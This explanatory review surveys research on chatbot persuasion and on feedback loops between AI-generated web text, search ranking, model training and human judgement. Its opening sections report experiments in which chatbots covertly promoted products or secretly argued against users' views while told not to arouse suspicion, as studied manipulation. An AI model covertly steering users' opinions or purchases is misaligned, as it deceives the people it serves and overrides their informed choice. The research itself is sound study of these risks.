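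Hiding the chatbot's intent made the promotion harder to notice but also halved its effect above chance, because faint praise is both harder to detect and less persuasive. The chatbot that hid its intent still did much better than placing sponsored books at the top of a search page. When the researchers later revealed the promotion, about 5% of the people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot gave up the book for a dollar after first choosing to keep it.

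A label that only identifies a message as AI-written seems to reduce persuasion less than a partisan warning does. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Readers rate stories lower when they are labelled as AI-written, but an argument may convince them regardless of who wrote it. The label also doesn't tell readers whose interests the message serves, as the partisan warnings claimed to do.

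People can also recognise a chatbot's slant without resisting it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which recognising a chatbot's bias did little to reduce its influence. In the 2025 study itself, participants did not know that their chatbot would argue from a particular set of values for more or less spending. Some moderate participants moved towards its position, while people with strong views often resisted or moved the other way. Brief training may help more than a label. Orchinik and Rand (2026), cited by Velez and colleagues, report that a short AI literacy lesson gave some protection against political persuasion.

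### Whether the effects survive in ordinary use

Critics object that these experiments guarantee a long conversation about the chosen subject, which a real persuader may struggle to get. To test this objection, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota into groups. For about eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The researchers did not tell these users. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

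The hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign would change the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The researchers call the smaller effect statistically significant, but they used a one-sided test, and the lower end of the usual 95% interval is zero.

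Four in ten people in the hidden-campaign group never saw a mention of basic income, although the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the campaign reached, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The rarity of persuasive conversations therefore explains a factor of only about two in the tenfold gap between the hidden campaign and the open conversation. Much of the rest is probably because passing remarks are less persuasive. A typical hidden attempt had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

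Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some users in the hidden campaign had last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.10 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

People in the hidden-campaign group noticed the persuasion slightly. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than other users did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They trusted it just as much, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages do not show how many people recognised the campaign. A company that argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

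Paid participants in the earlier experiments talked for longer than they had to, which suggests they were engaged. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that effects still present months later are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. These are good responses to doubts about whether opinions really changed, but they don't address the objection that such conversations are rare.

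The field experiment tested only a cautious campaign. Its chatbot was told not to arouse suspicion, raised the subject at most once in a session and had no special training in persuasion. When the researchers paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly slanted in its favour, opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So an undisclosed slant can have a lasting effect once people are discussing the subject.

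People sometimes raise politics with chatbots themselves. Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These small shares still represent many conversations, but the people who start them may be the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade.

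Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. The sender can choose the subject and contact people just before an election, though many will ignore the message. Researchers could measure the reach of such a system by working with a campaign to text a random half of a list of voters, then surveying both halves, including the people who never replied.

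## Feedback from machine-written text to shared knowledge

Most of the effect of a chatbot conversation wears off within months, but a web page can stay online for years, where search engines can rank it, chatbots can cite it and writers can borrow from it. Some researchers therefore expect a feedback loop in which machine-written text ranks higher, so people read and cite it more. Writers and AI developers would then reuse it in new pages and training data, and the next round of ranking would start with a larger share of machine-written text. Some evidence supports most of these steps, but no study appears to have followed the whole loop on the live web.

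### How much web text is AI-generated

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated run from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran one AI-text detector on every page and a second on the English pages, then corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate the rate of false alarms. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained writing that a model had produced or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

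*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages was 33%. Differences in method can evidently change the estimate threefold. Bestvater and colleagues reported what the detector flagged without correcting for what it missed, and they may have required stronger signs of AI before counting a page.

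Both figures include old pages that no chatbot could have written. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center, so these may not be typical. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in a different archive. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, they report that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI-written share of new English articles at 50%, which has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing agency, but it used three detectors and tested each on thousands of articles from before ChatGPT, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of them.

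If half of all new pages were AI-generated every year, the share of AI text on the whole web would rise towards half at a slowing rate. Visokay and colleagues found that the share is rising faster and faster. Their result and Graphite's could both be right, because Graphite counted only articles and lists. Nearly four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. These sites also hold about 70% of all pages, so the growth was only somewhat concentrated there.

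AI text is less common on sites where people are more likely to look. On the most central sites, a few hundred platforms and institutions such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The share was 29.5% for addresses ending in .com and about 6% for those ending in .gov or .edu. These shares are well below some forecasts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) mentions a 2022 Europol report citing an estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

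### How much of it search engines show

In 2025, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reported that 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated. Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT, so this figure is not comparable to the 50% of new articles that are AI-generated. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that Google demotes AI text.

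In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025 and looked for sites whose prose was mostly machine-written. Such sites made up 13.6% of those they could classify, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of queries. Their median rank was 12, against 11 for other sites. Bing seems to have ranked the two kinds of site almost alike, whereas many research retrievers rank AI rewrites above human originals. But because the study compared different sites, a ranking advantage from machine prose could have been cancelled out by a penalty for poor reputation. The detector also misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 it recognised none of 67 test sites the researchers had made with an updated AI website builder.

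The share of AI-generated text among the sources cited in AI answers varies much more. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and ran a detector on the cited pages they could read. The detector classed about 16% as AI-generated, from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used different questions and a different detector, and classed 42.7% of ChatGPT's sources in June 2026 as AI-generated or mixed, up from 38.9% in January.

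Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for the best product, place or business. On their more general questions, such as how to improve personal branding, the share was 27.5%. Sellers have more reason to publish pages that answer "best rucksack" questions than pages that answer general ones. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which had earlier reported that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT.

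### A worked model of the loop

Suppose half of a collection is human-written and a ranker doubles the odds that a reader sees AI text. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so human writing gets 33% of the attention. If writers then make the next collection by reworking what they read, and the same ranker sorts it, the odds double again to 4:1 and the human share falls to 20%. After ten rounds, the human share is about 0.1%.

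The picture changes if people keep writing. Let fresh human text make up 20% of each new collection, with the rest reworked as before. The human share is then 0.8 × 33% + 20%, or 47%, after one round and 44% after two, and it settles at 40%. In general it settles at

h = rk / (k − 1)

where k is the number by which the ranker multiplies the odds of AI text and r is the share of fresh human text in each round. The formula holds when the result is below 1. The starting share makes no difference, unless the collection begins with no AI text at all.

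| Ranker multiplies the odds by | 10% fresh human text | 20% fresh | 30% fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 45% |

The amount of new human writing therefore matters at least as much as the ranker's bias. With r at 50% and k at 2, the model even predicts that human text takes over completely, which shows how artificial the model is. AI text can enter it only when somebody reworks earlier AI text, whereas on the real web anyone can generate a page from scratch. That ease has probably raised the AI share far more than ranking has so far. The model also discards the old collection after every round, although real pages accumulate, and it assumes that a reworked human page still counts as human even if a chatbot reworked it.

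A doubling of the odds is plausible for pages designed to rank well. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 queries and gradually added pages written by a small GPT-5 model. The model was told to combine several of the original pages and include distinctive keywords. When half of the pages were AI-generated, they filled 68% of the top ten places under keyword search and 76% when a language model did the ranking, which multiplies the odds by about two and three respectively. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary machine prose, which keyword search has mostly ranked below human writing in other tests.

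Answers in this experiment stayed about 68% to 71% accurate. The AI pages were correct more often than the human ones (67% against 52%), perhaps because each AI page drew on several sources. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because the evidence had lost its diversity, but they inferred the loss from the share of AI pages and did not measure how much the pages differed in content. They also tested pages with deliberately altered facts. These took up about a fifth of the top ten places with keyword search, but almost none with the language model.

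### Simulations that feed answers back

Yu and colleagues added AI pages on a fixed schedule, so the system never read its own answers. Chen, He and colleagues had studied feedback in question answering earlier, in *Spiral of Silence* (2024). The title comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people stop voicing opinions they believe to be unpopular.

Druck and Smith's simulations do feed a model's answers back into its sources. A model answers a question ten times from real web pages. It then expands one of its answers into an online article, which either replaces one of the original pages or joins a pool that the model searches in the next round. Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items or, for questions without a list of items, when the answers in every pair they checked paraphrased each other. The question had collapsed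 by the end of 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%). Without the added articles, answers varied as much as chance would produce.

In the model's first ten answers about the best video games of all time, some games appeared every time and others only once. By the fifth round, each game appeared in every answer or in none. *Half-Life* was in all ten original answers but later disappeared. When the researchers ran another question nine times, different names remained each time, so the final consensus depended a good deal on chance.

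After just one of the original pages was replaced with an article by the model, the share of "best of" questions that had collapsed rose from 3% to 23%. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for AI-generated original pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. After adjusting for eight ratings of quality, Druck and Smith found that an article was 26 percentage points more likely to be cited if the model had written it, and that being AI-generated did not otherwise raise its chance of citation.

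Druck and Smith suggest that the model is biased towards itself, but it is hard to rule out that the articles were simply well suited to the questions. Each article expanded an answer to a question that the model then answered again from many of the same sources, so any writer might have relied on it. Druck and Smith plan to distinguish between these explanations by testing whether one model cites another's articles.

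The simulations also leave out fresh human writing, which kept the human share from vanishing in the worked model. A real search would return articles by many people using different models and instructions, so the model's own previous answer might be a small part of the text it retrieved. The result is most worrying for narrow questions on which few people publish.

### Model collapse and the value of old data

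AI text can also influence later models through their training data, even if no search engine shows it to a reader. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data, an effect they called model collapse.

Druck and Smith use a die to explain how outcomes disappear. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. A new die weighted to match those ten rolls can never show a 2, and neither can any die modelled on that one. The chance of losing at least one of the six numbers in the first round is about 73%. Rarer outcomes are more likely to disappear, and one with a probability of 1% has a 90% chance of being lost after ten rolls. In a language model, rare outcomes include unusual phrases, minority opinions and facts that few pages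 mention.

The die loses its numbers because each round discards the results of the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers would not discard earlier data this way. If they keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the error stays limited. In a simple regression model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every round, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first round. The total therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error, which is the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on.

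This is a strong reply to the claim that AI text on the web must ruin future models, because archives from before 2022 still exist and developers can filter newer pages. It is a weaker reply to worries about new knowledge. An archive from 2021 contains nothing about a product, law or disease that appeared in 2026, so a model has to learn about it from what people and machines have written since.

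### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

Relying on AI could narrow what the public knows even if the models never got worse. Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse" in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025). In the paper's theoretical model, people can learn in the traditional way, which draws on the full range of knowledge, or more cheaply from an AI that covers only the middle of that range. They choose whichever seems better value. When the AI option was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

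Unlike a language model, a person can notice that something is missing and go looking for it. If rare knowledge is valuable and people realise this, enough of them will make the extra effort to find it and keep it in circulation. However, they judge its value partly by what they have come across, and they come across less of it when they rely on answers that are easy to get. Peterson's figure of 2.3 depends on the assumed costs and distribution of knowledge, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

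Druck and Smith point to a form of this feedback that no detector could find. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes up the list in their own words, the article is human-written but its content comes from a machine. It would count as fresh human text in the worked model, even though it adds nothing new.

### People who pick up a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a bias grows as it passes from people to a machine and back. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people classified 53% of all groups as more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new groups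 as more sad.

The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. If labels are unrelated to the faces, a program will be right most often by always guessing the more common label. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every group of faces as sad. When the labels were nearly perfect but had the same slight bias towards "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

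New participants then judged each group, saw the network's answer and could change their minds. The researchers tracked the first judgement of each group, which people made before seeing the network's answer. The share of "sad" first judgements rose from 49.9% before the task to an average of 56.3% during it, and reached 61.4% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, the share barely changed (50.6% before and 51.5% during). Participants also switched their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

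The experiment covers only one turn of the feedback loop, because it did not train a second network on the newly biased judgements. Vague impressions of faces also differ from political opinions. But the researchers found a similar effect with a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After looking at such pictures, people more often chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, whereas people who looked at abstract patterns did not.

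People misjudged this influence. In a task about moving dots, one algorithm was always accurate and another overstated the share of dots moving to the right by about 25 percentage points. Participants said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had equal measured influence. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by only about two points. The accurate one made their estimates more accurate, so the same kind of learning can also improve people's judgement.

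People can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had students diagnose an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in an image. Some students got advice from a supposed AI, which was correct except on one type of image, where it was always wrong. These students misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images of that type, compared with 0.7 for students working alone. In a later experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away.

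### Better individual work and less variety

Variety can fall even if everyone makes a sensible choice. Suppose ten writers each have a different idea worth 6 out of 10, and a chatbot offers them all the same idea, worth 8. Each writer does better by accepting it, but someone who reads all ten pieces gets one idea instead of ten.

Doshi and Hauser found something like this in 2024, when they asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could request up to five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated their stories about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those of people without AI, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike. The effect may depend on how developers train a model. In a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with an earlier model that lacked this training. Röttger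 and colleagues later found that AI assistance also made writers seem more alike to readers.

The evidence is thinner for the web as a whole. Dolezal and colleagues compared websites by their embeddings and found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other sites were. But the cosine similarities were only 0.070 for the AI sites and 0.053 for the others, out of a possible 1, so two randomly chosen sites had very little in common in either group. The AI sites might also be more alike because more of them sell something.

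Average similarity was higher in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). But the share of AI text climbed steadily from 2022 to 2025, so it would also correlate with anything else that changed steadily over those years. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and factual accuracy or uniformity of writing style, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed that distinct styles were disappearing. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, so the researchers could have missed a modest loss of stylistic variety.

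Bestvater and colleagues counted features that AI writing is known for. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common on newly published pages, and the use of a set of words associated with AI, including "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Most of the rise in those words came between the first and second halves of 2023. The researchers found few AI-written pages from that period, so a change in the kinds of page sampled may explain much of the rise. From late 2023, use of the words rose by only 21%. Em dashes rose mainly from 2025 onwards.

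### Questions and edits on public knowledge sites

AI answers rely on sites that volunteers write. The four services that Allaham and Diakopoulos studied cited Wikipedia more than any other site, with about 3.6% of all citations. If people stop contributing because a chatbot already answers their questions, there will be less new human text, which matters as much in the worked model as any bias in ranking.

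Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the clearest case. The number of new questions was already falling before ChatGPT launched, so the total decline since then overstates the effect of AI. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared the site with similar ones in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was little help. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Other users scored posts similarly before and after the launch, which suggests that the site lost useful questions as well as trivial ones. A programmer who asks ChatGPT in private may get an equally good answer, but nobody else can find or correct it.

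The evidence for Wikipedia is less clear. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year and blamed AI answers and social media. The Foundation only suggested this cause, but the comparison of English articles with their French and German versions does tie some lost visits to Google's AI Overviews. Fewer page views also need not mean fewer contributors. Reeves, Yin and Simperl found no fall in edits or editors across 12 language editions after ChatGPT's launch. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that editing fell more on new, popular articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce than on articles whose content it could not. Total editing can hold steady while volunteers move away from the subjects that chatbots cover well, which may be the subjects that readers of AI answers depend on most.
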